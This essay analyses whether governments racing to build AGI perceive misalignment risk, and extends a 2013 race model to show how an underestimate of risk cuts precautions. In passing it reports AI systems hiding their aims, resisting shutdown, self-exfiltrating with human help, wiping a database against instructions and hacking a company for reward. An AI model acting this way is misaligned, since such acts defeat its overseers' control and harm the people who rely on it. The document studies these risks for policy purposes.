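# Whether states racing to build advanced AI see misalignment risk as AI lab leaders did

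## The assumption that AI racers know the danger

In an AI race, several developers, or the governments behind them, each try to be first to build a very powerful AI system. Researchers who modelled such races in the 2010s feared that the winner would hurry and build a system that caused a disaster. They assumed that the rivals understood this danger but hurried anyway, because going slowly meant letting someone else win. Governments have since joined the race, and this assumption may not hold for them. A president who wants to be first in AI may be fully aware of the danger or may never have thought about it, and it can be hard to tell which from the outside.

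### What the racers want to build

The usual goal of the race is artificial general intelligence, or AGI. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review that grew out of a 2023 summit of governments, defines it as a hypothetical AI that equals or surpasses human performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a plan from the company Google DeepMind, instead prepares for a system that matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Because the definitions are so loose, people can disagree about whether AGI exists even when they agree about what a particular machine can do. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) notes that many now expect AGI within a decade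 and that a few scholars think it is already here.

Superintelligence would come after AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and Rendall and colleagues suggest that it might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs. It matters to a race partly because some analysts believe that whoever has it first could dominate everyone else. It might also follow soon after AGI, because AI systems that do AI research could help to build better AI systems, which would be better still at that research, so a lead of a few months could become a very large one.

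Since September 2026 the American government has used "Super Intelligence", or "SI", to mean something quite different from superintelligence. President Trump ordered federal agencies to write it in place of "artificial intelligence". The order, quoted in Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, defines the new term as American law already defined the old one, so a program that recommends films now counts as SI. Tom's Guide's *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’* points out that a government document on the risks of super intelligence might concern today's chatbots or a future machine cleverer than any human. An American official who talks about SI is therefore not necessarily expressing a view about superintelligence.

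### Misalignment, misuse and loss of control

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. It can happen because developers train modern systems by rewarding results that look right, rather than writing out their behaviour line by line, and a system may learn an aim that only resembles the intended one. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes a robotic arm trained to grasp objects using ratings from people who watched it through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object, and the raters rewarded it because this looked like a grasp.

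Nobody wanted that result. Now suppose the training had worked, and a burglar used the arm to lift a necklace out of a display case. The arm would do exactly what its user asked, and the harm would come from the burglar. This is misuse, which means harm done by people who use an AI system as they intend. Cyberattacks and propaganda are the standard examples. Shah and colleagues distinguish misuse from misalignment by whether the adversary is the user or the AI itself, though they count as misuse only what goes against the developer's wishes. That definition works for a company worried about its customers, but less well for a state, which may build a model in order to attack somebody with it. For states, the useful definition is the wider one, which also covers harm the developer intends.

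The distinction between misuse and misalignment matters because the protections differ. To prevent misuse, Shah and colleagues propose guarding the model from theft, vetting users and watching for suspicious requests. To address misalignment, they propose improving oversight during training, then treating the trained model as a company would treat an employee who might work against it. A government could therefore spend heavily on keeping AI away from terrorists without addressing misalignment. Reducing one risk could even increase the other. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want can also do what malicious people want. The two risks can also occur together. Shah and colleagues imagine a misaligned system that recruits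 a criminal to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers.

Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer correct, stop or contain an AI system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the phrase for severe cases, where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. They connect it to misalignment because a system with the wrong goal might hide what it was doing, or resist being switched off, so that it could keep pursuing that goal. But either can happen without the other. The grasping arm was misaligned, and nobody lost control of it. Someone could also deliberately instruct an AI to escape supervision, or a society could come to rely on AI for so many decisions that it could no longer take them back, even if the AI had only the aims its developers gave it. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that existing work on the subject often doesn't define control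 or specify what people lose when they lose it. A minister who warns of loss of control may therefore be worried about something unrelated to misaligned AI, so a listener has to find out what the minister means.

Haste makes misalignment more dangerous, because a misaligned system can pass its tests. *Off Target* describes a second experiment, in which researchers trained an agent to run through obstacle courses and reach a coin that always lay at the far right. When they moved the coin, the agent ran to the right-hand edge anyway. Going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so the researchers could not tell which the agent had learned until they moved the coin. To catch such errors, a developer must test the system under many conditions and then work out what went wrong, which takes time that a competitor may not be spending. Making a system more capable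 does not solve the problem either. CNAS points out that if a targeting system has learned to pick the wrong targets, greater skill may only make it better at finding them.

### A race between teams that know the risk

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a short technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, presents the model most directly relevant to this assumption. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has some level of skill and chooses how many precautions to take. Precautions slow a team down, so a less skilled team can compensate by taking fewer of them. The first team to finish produces either a success or a disaster, and the odds depend only on the precautions that team took.

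No team in this model wants a disaster, but each may also want to stop its rivals from winning. A team that trims its precautions slightly is more likely to beat a rival, but also slightly more likely to cause a catastrophe if it wins. If it minds the rival's victory enough, it will accept that risk. Every other team faces the same choice and trims as well. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that this could proceed in small steps, with each team cutting a little in response to the last cut, until none can gain by cutting further. Where skill counts for almost nothing and risk-taking for almost everything, the teams end up taking no precautions at all. The danger falls as the teams' enmity falls, which is why Armstrong and colleagues recommend building trust and merging projects.

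All of this reasoning tacitly assumes that every team knows how its level of safety relates to the probability of disaster. To decide whether a cut in safety is worth making, a team has to compare the extra chance of winning with the extra chance of disaster, so it must know how large both are. In the model, every team knows that a winner that took full precautions runs no risk, one that took none is certain to cause a disaster, and one that took nine tenths of full precautions faces a one-in-ten chance. A team need not know what its rivals believe, since it only has to respond to what they do. But the same scale applies to every team and they all read it correctly, so they share a view of the danger whether or not they discuss it.

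Armstrong and colleagues study ignorance of who is ahead in the race, but they assume that every team understands the danger perfectly. They compare teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's, and find, to their surprise, that the race is safest when nobody knows anything about capability. This result gives no reason to think that ignorance of the danger would also be safe. In a footnote, they list uncertainty about safety levels and outcomes among several possible refinements to the model. Leaving it out was a fair simplification for an eight-page paper about rivalry.

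Outside the model, nobody knows how large the danger is. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts consider loss of control implausible while others take human extinction seriously as an outcome, and that experts disagree about what AI will be able to do, how it will tend to behave, and where people will use it. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers gave at least even odds that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also quote the researcher Rose Hadshar's conclusion that it is hard to be extremely confident either that such AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. So no racer can know the danger as the model assumes. We can check a weaker version of the assumption against evidence, that each racer believes the risk of misalignment is serious enough to weigh when it decides how fast to go. A racer that has studied the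 risk and thinks it improbable is also in a different position from one that has never considered it, even if both go equally fast.

### From laboratories to states

Armstrong and colleagues wrote about teams of AI designers and mentioned nations only in passing, as groups between which it would be good to build trust. Twelve years later, Hendrycks and colleagues focused on states, describing governments that see AI as a means to military dominance and are drawn into a race for it. They also applied the idea of a shared disaster to states, writing that a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others. In 2026, Rendall and colleagues assumed that the racers would be the United States and China.

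A state racer is a government that treats being first in advanced AI as a national aim and acts on it. The United States has repeatedly described itself this way. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to race to AGI. In July 2025 the White House published a policy plan titled "Winning the AI Race". The executive order creating the Genesis Mission, a programme to speed up scientific discovery with AI, placed the country in a "decisive race", according to TRT World's *Trump signs executive order creating 'Genesis Mission' AI initiative*.

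Rendall and colleagues see no clear public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's judgement that this story is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They point out that the United States has not consistently acted like a racer either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They worry that talk of a race could push China into one.

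Companies still do most of the building, but states now make some of the decisions. Skadden's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), a law firm's briefing on the July plan, lists the ways the federal government planned to secure American dominance, including deregulation, permits, government purchasing and export controls. Each of these affects how fast developers go and how much checking they have to do. The 2013 model gave that choice to a team of designers, but part of it now belongs to officials who have never trained an AI system.

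The premise was at least plausible for the designers. The literature on AI risk that Armstrong and colleagues drew on was small, and a founder who had read it knew the argument for the danger before hiring a first engineer. One can examine the record of what such founders believed and whether they acted on it, but that record is not evidence of what a president, a ministry or an army believes. People reach those positions without reading about misalignment, and they encounter AI mixed in with other concerns. Hendrycks and colleagues name rival states, rogue actors and uncontrolled AI as three threats to national security. Security ministries routinely deal with the first two, while the third is new to them, and a ministry could be thoroughly alarmed about AI because of rival states and rogue actors alone.

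Writers have attributed opposite views of the risk to officials. Rendall and colleagues quote a passage in which Hendrycks and colleagues imagine that rivalry could push officials "to tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. Such officials would be knowingly taking a gamble, like the racers in the 2013 model. But Rendall and colleagues also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because they have no experience of it, and warn that this complacency may lead states to underestimate the risk. Each description could be right about some officials, but both can't be true of the same official at once, because nobody can knowingly accept a risk they believe is fictional. Neither passage is based on a count of what officials actually believe.

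Do the states in the race see the danger of misalignment, and how large do they think it is? If they don't see it, how does the race change? Armstrong and colleagues recommended trust and merged projects for teams that would prefer to be careful but feel the race prevents it, so a government that sees no need for care may require a different approach.

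## What it means for a state to perceive misalignment risk

Whether a state sees misalignment risk is really several questions: whether its officials have come across the idea, how large and how close they think the danger is, and whether they say in public what they think. Separating these questions gives five positions that a state can hold, and a state in any of them can race to build advanced AI.

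### Five positions

The simplest case is a state whose leaders are unaware of misalignment risk. A president's briefings on AI, for example, might cover chip exports, jobs and a rival's progress. If nobody has ever mentioned misalignment to her, it plays no part in her decision to order a national laboratory to finish its next model by the summer.

A state can also talk constantly about AI danger without meaning misalignment. Suppose an interior minister warns that AI must never slip out of human control, then opens an office to stop chatbots from discussing the ruling party's past. His fear is sincere, but it is about what citizens might read. In another country, the same warning might refer to terrorists using AI to make a pathogen, or to drones that fire without orders. The drones sound closest to misalignment, but a drone designed to fire without orders is working as intended when it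 does. If these governments race, they do so unaware of misalignment risk, even though their speeches sound like a safety researcher's.

A state that discounts the risk has understood it and set it aside. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (Wasil, Smith and colleagues, 2024) describes a fictional government like this in a planning exercise. Its security officials know that AI systems might speed up AI research until nobody could control the result, but they rank this risk below China and AI-enabled weapons. According to Rendall and colleagues, people commonly set such scenarios aside because they think them too improbable or too far in the future. An official who gives disaster a one-in-a-million chance may never act, while one who expects it in thirty years should act once it looks three years away. In February 2026, an official who thought the risk was distant could have cited the new International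 AI Safety Report, which, as Computer Weekly reported, found that AI systems could not yet create a loss-of-control scenario. But the report also found too little evidence to say when or how they would become able to, so it gave no reason to think that the date was distant.

A state can believe the risk is serious and still accept it. For example, a prime minister might read an assessment that gives the next system a one-in-ten chance of escaping control, find it convincing, and approve the system anyway because he thinks a hostile neighbour will otherwise have one first. The racers in the 2013 model likewise know the risk they are taking.

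Finally, a state can believe that the risk is serious and deny it. The prime minister in the previous example could believe the same assessment but tell parliament that runaway AI belongs in films, perhaps to avoid a panic or to keep investors calm. He would still be a knowing racer, but nobody outside his office could learn this from what he says. Sincerity is hard to judge on other AI questions too. Rendall and colleagues think that some of the people who describe a Chinese race to superintelligence probably believe it, while others may be exaggerating the threat on purpose.

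### What officials may mean by loss of control

"Loss of control" has no settled meaning, which makes it harder to tell whether a state that uses the phrase fears misalignment or something else. In *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) looked for a settled definition in the literature on AI and in other safety-critical industries, and found none. In American defence documents, the phrase can refer to an adversary seizing an autonomous or nuclear weapon, to stolen information, or to a mishap in air combat, so a general who promises to prevent loss of control may not be talking about misalignment.

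Definitions of loss of control written for AI also differ. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI describes it as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The fuller text, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), lists misalignment as one possible source of the risk, along with others such as self-replication and deception. Stix and colleagues say this definition arguably covers things that have already happened, such as a coding system wiping a company's production database after users told it to change nothing. The definition in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report would exclude that case, because it required that there be "no clear path to regaining control". A bill from the American senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal uses a broader definition than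 the EU's, which includes any system that operates beyond the scope its designers or operators intended. Two officials could therefore agree that loss of control is a real risk while one is thinking of a deleted database and the other of human extinction.

Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. "Deviation" covers harm that is fairly easy to contain and costs less than about $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to stop. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and maximally severe, as in extinction. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for their costs to be estimated, and four of those 12 ended in extinction. An official who has heard only the extinction scenarios and thinks them absurd may never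 have been asked about bounded loss of control.

The degrees measure how bad an event is, not what caused it. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, starts from the severe cases that Bengio and colleagues have in mind and divides the ones in which people could still regain control into adversarial and accidental cases. In adversarial cases, an AI system works to undermine human control. In accidental cases, people have come to depend on AI too heavily, or many systems interact too fast for anyone to supervise them. Misalignment belongs mainly with the adversarial cases. A finance ministry that installs automatic cut-offs against runaway trading programs has prepared for an accident, but may never have considered that a system could resist the cut-off.

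Translation adds another difficulty. *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), from Tsinghua CISS, a security studies centre in Beijing, found no established Chinese definition of *shikong*, the word for loss of control, as applied to AI. It proposed that the word apply when a system fails to operate according to the objectives people intended, or when people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. This is close to what most AI researchers mean by misalignment and loss of control. But under the same heading, the glossary includes two passages from China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a government-backed document of September 2025. One describes an AI that becomes self-aware and competes with humanity for control. The other describes terrorists who learn from an AI how to build nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, which is misuse. A Chinese official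 who warns of *shikong* could mean either risk.

It also matters who is supposed to be in control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* argues that control is always relative to somebody, so one group can have it when another has lost it. The 2026 *Q&A* from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, defines loss of control from the point of view of a model's human operator. A ruling party might define it from its own point of view. The party could regard an AI that obeys dissidents as out of control, and feel secure with a powerful AI that it wrongly believed to be loyal.

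### Why racing does not reveal belief

If a foreign intelligence service learned that a country had doubled its spending on data centres and cut the testing of new models from six months to two, it could not tell from this what the country's leaders believe about misalignment risk. A government unaware of the risk would make these changes because it sees nothing that four more months of testing would protect it from. A government worried about what chatbots say about party history would make them once its filters worked. A government that discounts the risk would think it too unlikely or too remote to justify the extra months. A government that accepts the risk would make the same changes because it thinks losing the race would be worse, and so would one that denies the risk only in public.

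A state might even speed up because it fears misalignment. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that the United States should compete hard for a lead, partly so that it could later give up some of it to get safety right. Rendall and colleagues object that he assumed Washington would consider safety an important goal. His plan works only if the winner believes in the danger when the time comes to slow down, and winning would not ensure that. A slow pace is equally hard to interpret, because a state that cannot buy enough chips will look cautious whatever it thinks.

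Written policy can also leave doubt about how a state perceives misalignment risk. CNAS quotes the Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy appears to recognize the danger and knowingly accept it, but it doesn't define alignment. CNAS points out that the Pentagon's own AI lexicon defines it as a measure of whether models represent human preferences or values in what they do and produce. An official using that definition might picture a model that lectures soldiers about ethics. Another might picture a real but minor fault, and so be discounting the risk. The sentence is some evidence against complete unawareness, since somebody in the Pentagon knew the word, but it doesn't show how large a danger that person had in mind.

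### Tests that separate the positions

Better evidence comes from situations where the five positions would lead to different choices. A knowing racer cuts precautions because they slow it down, so it should be willing to take precautions that don't. Gruetzemacher lists several that require no slowdown in AI development, including switches that let people physically shut down energy infrastructure and hardware that stops an autonomous system from acting without cryptographic authorisation. If a government has never looked into such measures, there is reason to doubt its claim that it takes misalignment seriously and that only its rival's speed prevents it from being careful.

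Such measures are an imperfect sign that a government perceives misalignment risk. Emergency switches also help against saboteurs, and authorisation hardware helps against hackers, so a government may install both without considering misalignment. A government that believes in the danger may fail to install them because it is disorganised or lacks money, or because the engineers who could do the work are busy building models. One that denies the risk in public may avoid any precaution it would have to explain.

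A state's response to an incident with no human attacker also helps show whether it perceives misalignment risk. Every government reacts when terrorists use a new technology, so its response to an attack by people reveals little about its view of misalignment. In the summer of 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of the incident as evidence that AI systems will knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward. A government that thinks only of misuse would look for the person behind such an attack and, if it found nobody, might treat it as a software fault. A government that perceives misalignment risk would want to know what the agents were pursuing and whether other systems trained in the same way would do the same.

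But governments also respond to damage and headlines, and a minister who demands action after a break-in may care about the break-in and not its cause. That cause may be a pure malfunction, which Stix and colleagues separate from misalignment but which could also lead to a loss of control. A vigorous inquiry into a malfunction is weak evidence that anyone fears a system with aims of its own. An incident can also teach an unaware government about the danger, so its response may reflect beliefs it did not hold when it decided how fast to develop AI.

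A state might fund alignment research without fearing catastrophe, because alignment could also help it deploy military AI faster. CNAS expects trust to become the main limit on military AI, because commanders won't connect a system to live operations unless they are confident of what it will do. It predicts that the advantage will go to whoever can field reliable systems. The word "alignment" can also mislead. A government might use it to describe training a model to repeat official opinions, and might fund real alignment research under the name "robustness".

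What a state funds can help show whether it perceives misalignment risk. CNAS recommends exercises in which a team plays a model that is working against its own operators, to test whether the safeguards would catch it. An agency that pays for these exercises has at least imagined a misaligned system. But its motive could instead be to guard against enemy tampering, since CNAS notes that many of the same tools also detect tampered models.

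The last test is whether a state would accept a limit on AI development that bound its rivals equally and that each side could verify. A government that takes the risk only because a rival is racing should want such a limit, while one unaware of the risk would see only a disadvantage, and perhaps a trick. Rendall and colleagues treat it as an open question whether states would accept the monitoring this requires. A state that believes in the danger might still refuse because it distrusts the inspections or expects the inspectors to spy. A state that doesn't believe in it might agree because it is behind and wants to stop the leader from advancing, or might propose a limit it expects the other side to reject, just to get credit for the offer. An offer is stronger evidence that a state sees the risk when that state is ahead and would open its own data centres to inspection.

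The tests are more useful together than separately because they can mislead for different reasons. Fear of saboteurs could explain why a government installs an emergency switch, but not why it funds research into whether models conceal their aims. The tests do little to distinguish a government that openly accepts the risk from one that privately believes in it but denies it. Telling them apart requires comparing what officials say in public with what they say or write in private.

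### Whose belief counts

Within one state, a president, an intelligence service, a technical agency and a procurement office may hold four different views of misalignment risk, and whose view matters depends on the decision. A leader can sign a treaty or order a halt. The security services influence what the leader hears about and how urgent it seems. Technical agencies usually understand misalignment best, but they may have no say over the pace of development. In *Engineering a Safer World*, a researcher describes modelling loss of control at the British government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, and calls the concept "slippery". Part of the British state was therefore working on the danger that year, whether or not the cabinet ever discussed it.

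The same caution applies to China's Framework 2.0, which is good evidence that the idea of misalignment risk has reached the Chinese state but doesn't show whether the people who could slow a project down share its concerns. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, presents the framework as a statement of how Chinese technical experts and policy advisers understand the risks, and also notes the Communist Party's "unwavering focus" on risks from information content. China Daily (2025) reports that Wang Yingchun, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, wrote in a commentary on the internet regulator's website that the framework guards national security, social stability and humanity's long-term survival. He didn't have to say which would come first if they conflicted. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging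 AI Risks* adds that much of the academic debate seems to have had limited influence on policy, and that the regulator has updated the framework annually instead of rushing out new binding laws.

A state's procedures and budgets can imply a belief that few of its officials hold, or fail to reflect a belief that many of them hold. Wasil and colleagues observed in 2024 that the US government's National Preparedness Report included no AI-related risks, and they recommended written plans, regular drills and a hotline with trained staff. In a hypothetical emergency they describe, worried employees at an AI company don't know whom in government to contact. A government that unprepared would respond as if it were unaware of misalignment risk, even if half its officials were very worried about it.

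A state can also adopt measures that might help with misalignment without perceiving the risk. According to CNAS, the defence authorisation act for 2026 requires the Pentagon to develop standard ways of assessing AI models and to set up a senior committee on advanced AI. It also requires the intelligence agencies to set standards for testing AI before they buy it. Officials will have to carry out these duties even if they have never heard of misalignment. CNAS also urges them to treat alignment as a problem distinct from general reliability, which suggests that they could meet the requirements without doing so.

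Evidence about individuals needs to be matched to the offices they hold. A survey of American practitioners shows what people in the system think, but doesn't establish what the government will do. An article signed by a minister, such as one by Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, may express his own view, his ministry's or the Party's. Disagreement inside a government can also look like deceit. A president might sincerely call runaway AI a fantasy while one of her agencies rehearses for it. A foreign analyst may then conclude that she is lying about the danger, when she has never read the agency's plans.

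## How misjudged risk changes a model of the race

A government's beliefs about misalignment matter to the rest of the world only if they change how the race goes. The 2013 model by Armstrong and colleagues is useful for studying whether they do, because one can solve it by hand and change its assumption that everyone knows the danger without changing anything else.

### The model in symbols

Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (every precaution). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) describes capability as how quickly a team could develop the AI with its talent, money and other resources if it took no precautions. A team's score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That team avoids a disaster with probability s.

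Each team values winning safely at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that rival. A team with e = 0 doesn't mind who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues note that some teams might hate each other even more, but they leave such teams out.

Now take two teams that know each other's capabilities, with the leader ahead by an amount Δ (delta). The follower can still win, but only if its safety is lower than the leader's by slightly more than Δ. If the leader's safety is s, a follower that overtakes has a chance of about s − Δ of avoiding disaster, so overtaking is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth (1 − e)s, because the leader succeeds with probability s and the follower then gets 1 − e. The follower is indifferent when

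s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e.

This is the most safety the leader can choose without giving the follower a reason to overtake. If the leader chose less, the follower would still rather lose to a fairly careful rival than win with a reckless project of its own. When Δ/e exceeds 1, the leader can take every precaution and still win.

If the lead is 0.3 and enmity is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40%. The follower values overtaking and staying behind equally, at 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake.

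This agrees with the formula in Armstrong and colleagues' report, which gives the same reason: at this point, the follower's gain from winning does not make up for the extra risk. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) provides an independent check, using a more general model in which luck also helps decide the winner. As the role of luck shrinks to nothing, the leader's safety approaches Δ/e and the follower's approaches (1 − e) times that, or 0.3 in the example. The follower therefore stays just close enough behind to stop the leader from adding precautions.

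### Information about capability

Armstrong and colleagues found that information makes the race more dangerous by comparing this case with two others, in which teams know less about capability. They assume that capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and some maximum. If two fully hostile teams race and the maximum is 1.5, their formulas give a 25% chance of disaster when neither team knows any capability, even its own. The chance rises to 50% when each team knows only its own capability, and to about 52% when each knows both. They thought the case in which teams know no capabilities was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, when people knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build.

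A team that doesn't know any team's capability, including its own, has little to gain from cutting safety, because it can't tell whether a small cut would win the race or be wasted. A team that knows only its own capability has reason to cut safety heavily when it is weak, but a weak team wins only when its rivals are weak too. When all capabilities are public, any two closely matched teams will cut safety heavily, however strong they are.

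Knowing a rival's capability doesn't always raise the risk of disaster. If enmity is 0.5 and the maximum capability is 0.4, the chance of disaster is about 82% when each team knows only its own capability and 73% when all capabilities are public. It is still lowest, at 60%, when no team knows any capability, even its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, in their model, public information is more dangerous than private information only when luck matters so little that a small advantage in performance makes victory very likely.

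In all of these comparisons, "information" means information about capability, and every team still knows the danger exactly.

### A follower that sees part of the risk

The following extension to the model is worked out here. It does not come from Armstrong and colleagues, and nobody has peer-reviewed it.

Let q be the share of the true risk that a racer sees. When the true chance of disaster is 1 − s, the racer believes it is q(1 − s), and believes the chance of avoiding disaster is 1 − q(1 − s). The same q applies to its own project and its rival's. A knowing racer has q = 1, even if it denies the risk in public. An unaware racer has q = 0, even if it worries constantly about AI misuse. A discounting racer has a q between 0 and 1.

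Suppose that the follower misjudges the risk and that the leader knows by how much. The follower still compares overtaking with letting the leader win, but it now uses the chances it believes in. It is indifferent when

1 − q(1 − s + Δ) = (1 − e)(1 − q(1 − s)), which gives s = Δ/e − (1 − q)/q.

The first term is the original result, and the second is the safety the leader gives up because of the follower's mistake, which is zero when the follower sees all of the risk and grows as q falls. But the leader's safety never has to fall below Δ, because the follower can't take fewer than zero precautions. So the leader's safety is the larger of Δ and the formula's value, up to a maximum of 1. A follower unaware of the risk would overtake whenever it could, and the leader's safety would be Δ.

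In the example with a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.5, the results are:

| Share of the risk the follower sees | Leader's safety | True chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.60 | 40% |
| 90% | 0.49 | 51% |
| 80% | 0.35 | 65% |
| About 77% or less | 0.30 | 70% |

If the follower sees 80% of the risk and the leader keeps its safety at 0.6, the follower thinks letting the leader win is worth 0.34 and overtaking is worth 0.44. The leader has to reduce its safety to 0.35 before both options look equally good to the follower, at 0.24 each. The leader fully understands the danger but takes fewer precautions because its rival doesn't, which adds 25 percentage points to the chance of disaster.

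A mistake of this size matters so much because only fear of disaster keeps the follower from overtaking. If the follower sees 80% of the risk, the effect on the leader is the same as if the follower's enmity rose from 0.5 to about 0.86. If the follower sees about 77% or less, the leader's safety is 0.3, as it would be against a fully hostile rival that saw all of the risk. A leader that looked only at how hard the follower was racing could easily mistake an underestimate of the risk for enmity.

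Disaster also becomes more likely if the leader overestimates how much of the risk the follower sees. A leader that assumed the follower saw all of it would keep its safety at 0.6. The follower, seeing only 80%, would overtake with safety just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster would be slightly over 70%, compared with 65% if the leader knew about the follower's mistake and allowed for it. It would help if the follower instead exaggerated the risk by a fifth, because the leader could then raise its safety to about 0.77.

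With zero enmity, a follower's misperception does no such harm. The follower doesn't mind who wins, and overtaking adds some danger, so if it sees any risk at all, it will let the leader win, and the leader can take every precaution. More generally, the leader can do this whenever e is no greater than q times Δ. In the example, enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to 0.3 if the follower saw all the risk, but to 0.15 if it saw only half. Armstrong and colleagues' advice to reduce enmity therefore still works when the follower misjudges the danger, but enmity has to fall further.

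Sharing the prize can have a similar effect. Bova and colleagues study a "windfall clause", in which developers promise in advance to give away part of any enormous profits from AI, and show that it works like a reduction in enmity. If we generously assume that the follower values the gifts as much as its own victory, then in the example, promising to give away 40% of the prize would be enough for full safety against a follower that saw all of the risk, but 70% would be needed against one that saw half.

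Misperceiving the risk also reduces safety when nobody knows anyone's capability. If all the teams see the same share q of the risk, each team's safety again falls by (1 − q)/q. For the two fully hostile teams whose chance of disaster was 25%, seeing only 80% of the risk raises that chance to 50%. If they see less than about 57%, they take no precautions and disaster is certain, because neither has a known lead to rely on. Underestimating the risk can therefore cancel all the safety this race gains from teams not knowing anyone's capability.

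### A leader that misjudges the risk

So far, the leader's beliefs about the danger haven't mattered. In the original model, the only drawback of safety is that it slows a team down, so a leader that is sure to win takes as many precautions as it can without letting the follower overtake it. It would do this even if it thought the risk was only 1% of its true size, since those precautions wouldn't reduce its chance of winning.

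In practice, precautions also cost money and take skilled people's time. Suppose that each unit of safety lowers the leader's payoff by k, on the scale where a safe victory is worth 1, and that the follower's calculation stays the same. The leader then expects 1 − q(1 − s) − ks from winning, where q is now the share of the true risk that the leader perceives. An extra unit of safety raises this expected payoff by q and lowers it by k. The leader therefore adopts as much safety as the follower allows if q is greater than k, and none otherwise.

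For example, let k be 0.2, so that taking every precaution would mean sacrificing a fifth of the value of winning. With the usual lead and enmity and a fully aware follower, a leader that sees 30% of the risk still chooses a safety of 0.6, but one that sees 10% chooses zero, which in this model makes disaster certain. The drop is sudden because each unit of safety requires the same sacrifice and reduces the risk by the same amount. If each further precaution required a larger sacrifice than the last, the leader's safety would fall more gradually as it saw less of the risk.

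In the example, a leader that underestimates the risk can do more damage than a follower that does, but only if its error is much larger. A follower that misses 10% of the risk already makes the leader less safe. If the follower misses about 23%, the chance of disaster reaches 70%, and larger errors by the follower don't raise it further. A leader can miss almost 80% of the risk and still take as many precautions as before, but if it misses more than that, disaster is certain.

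A bigger lead protects against a careless follower, because the leader can always choose a safety of Δ and still win. Neither a bigger lead nor better relations would help with a careless leader, which already has room for precautions but thinks they aren't worth taking. It would build the unsafe system even if it had no enemies and no close competitor. Somebody would have to convince it that the risk was larger, make precautions less burdensome, or require them.

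These calculations leave out much of what could happen in a real race. In the model, the leader is certain to win if it keeps its score high enough, but in a real race a follower that takes few precautions might win by luck. The losers' experiments are also harmless in the model, but a losing state could cause a disaster while testing its system. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that when the loser's safety also affects the outcome, states that don't know their capabilities take fewer precautions, because each state bears the full burden of its own caution but gets only part of the benefit.

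Each racer also chooses its level of safety once and never changes it. A real government might learn from an accident, or become more worried as its systems became more capable. It might also misjudge the danger in ways a single number can't describe. For example, it might understand that a careless project was dangerous but believe that half the available precautions would remove the risk completely. The extension also treats each state as having one belief and one level of safety, though its president, army and companies may disagree about both.

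The percentages depend on these simplifications and on the assumption that a winner that takes no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts for any real race.

### What other race models assume about beliefs

Other researchers have relaxed many of the original model's assumptions but have usually still assumed that racers know how dangerous the technology is. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the two states may be unsure of each other's capabilities, but both know the probability of disaster at every level of safety. The historical mistakes that Emery-Xu and colleagues discuss are also mostly about capability. In 1957 the US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and might have hundreds by 1959. When the US government learned in 1961 that this was wrong, the United States had 40 and the Soviet Union had four.

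Emery-Xu and colleagues also mention the physicist Edward Teller's fear that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Teller urged the US government to delay the bomb so that scientists could do more calculations, which showed that the disaster was improbable. At least some of the people building the weapon had considered the danger and tried to measure it.

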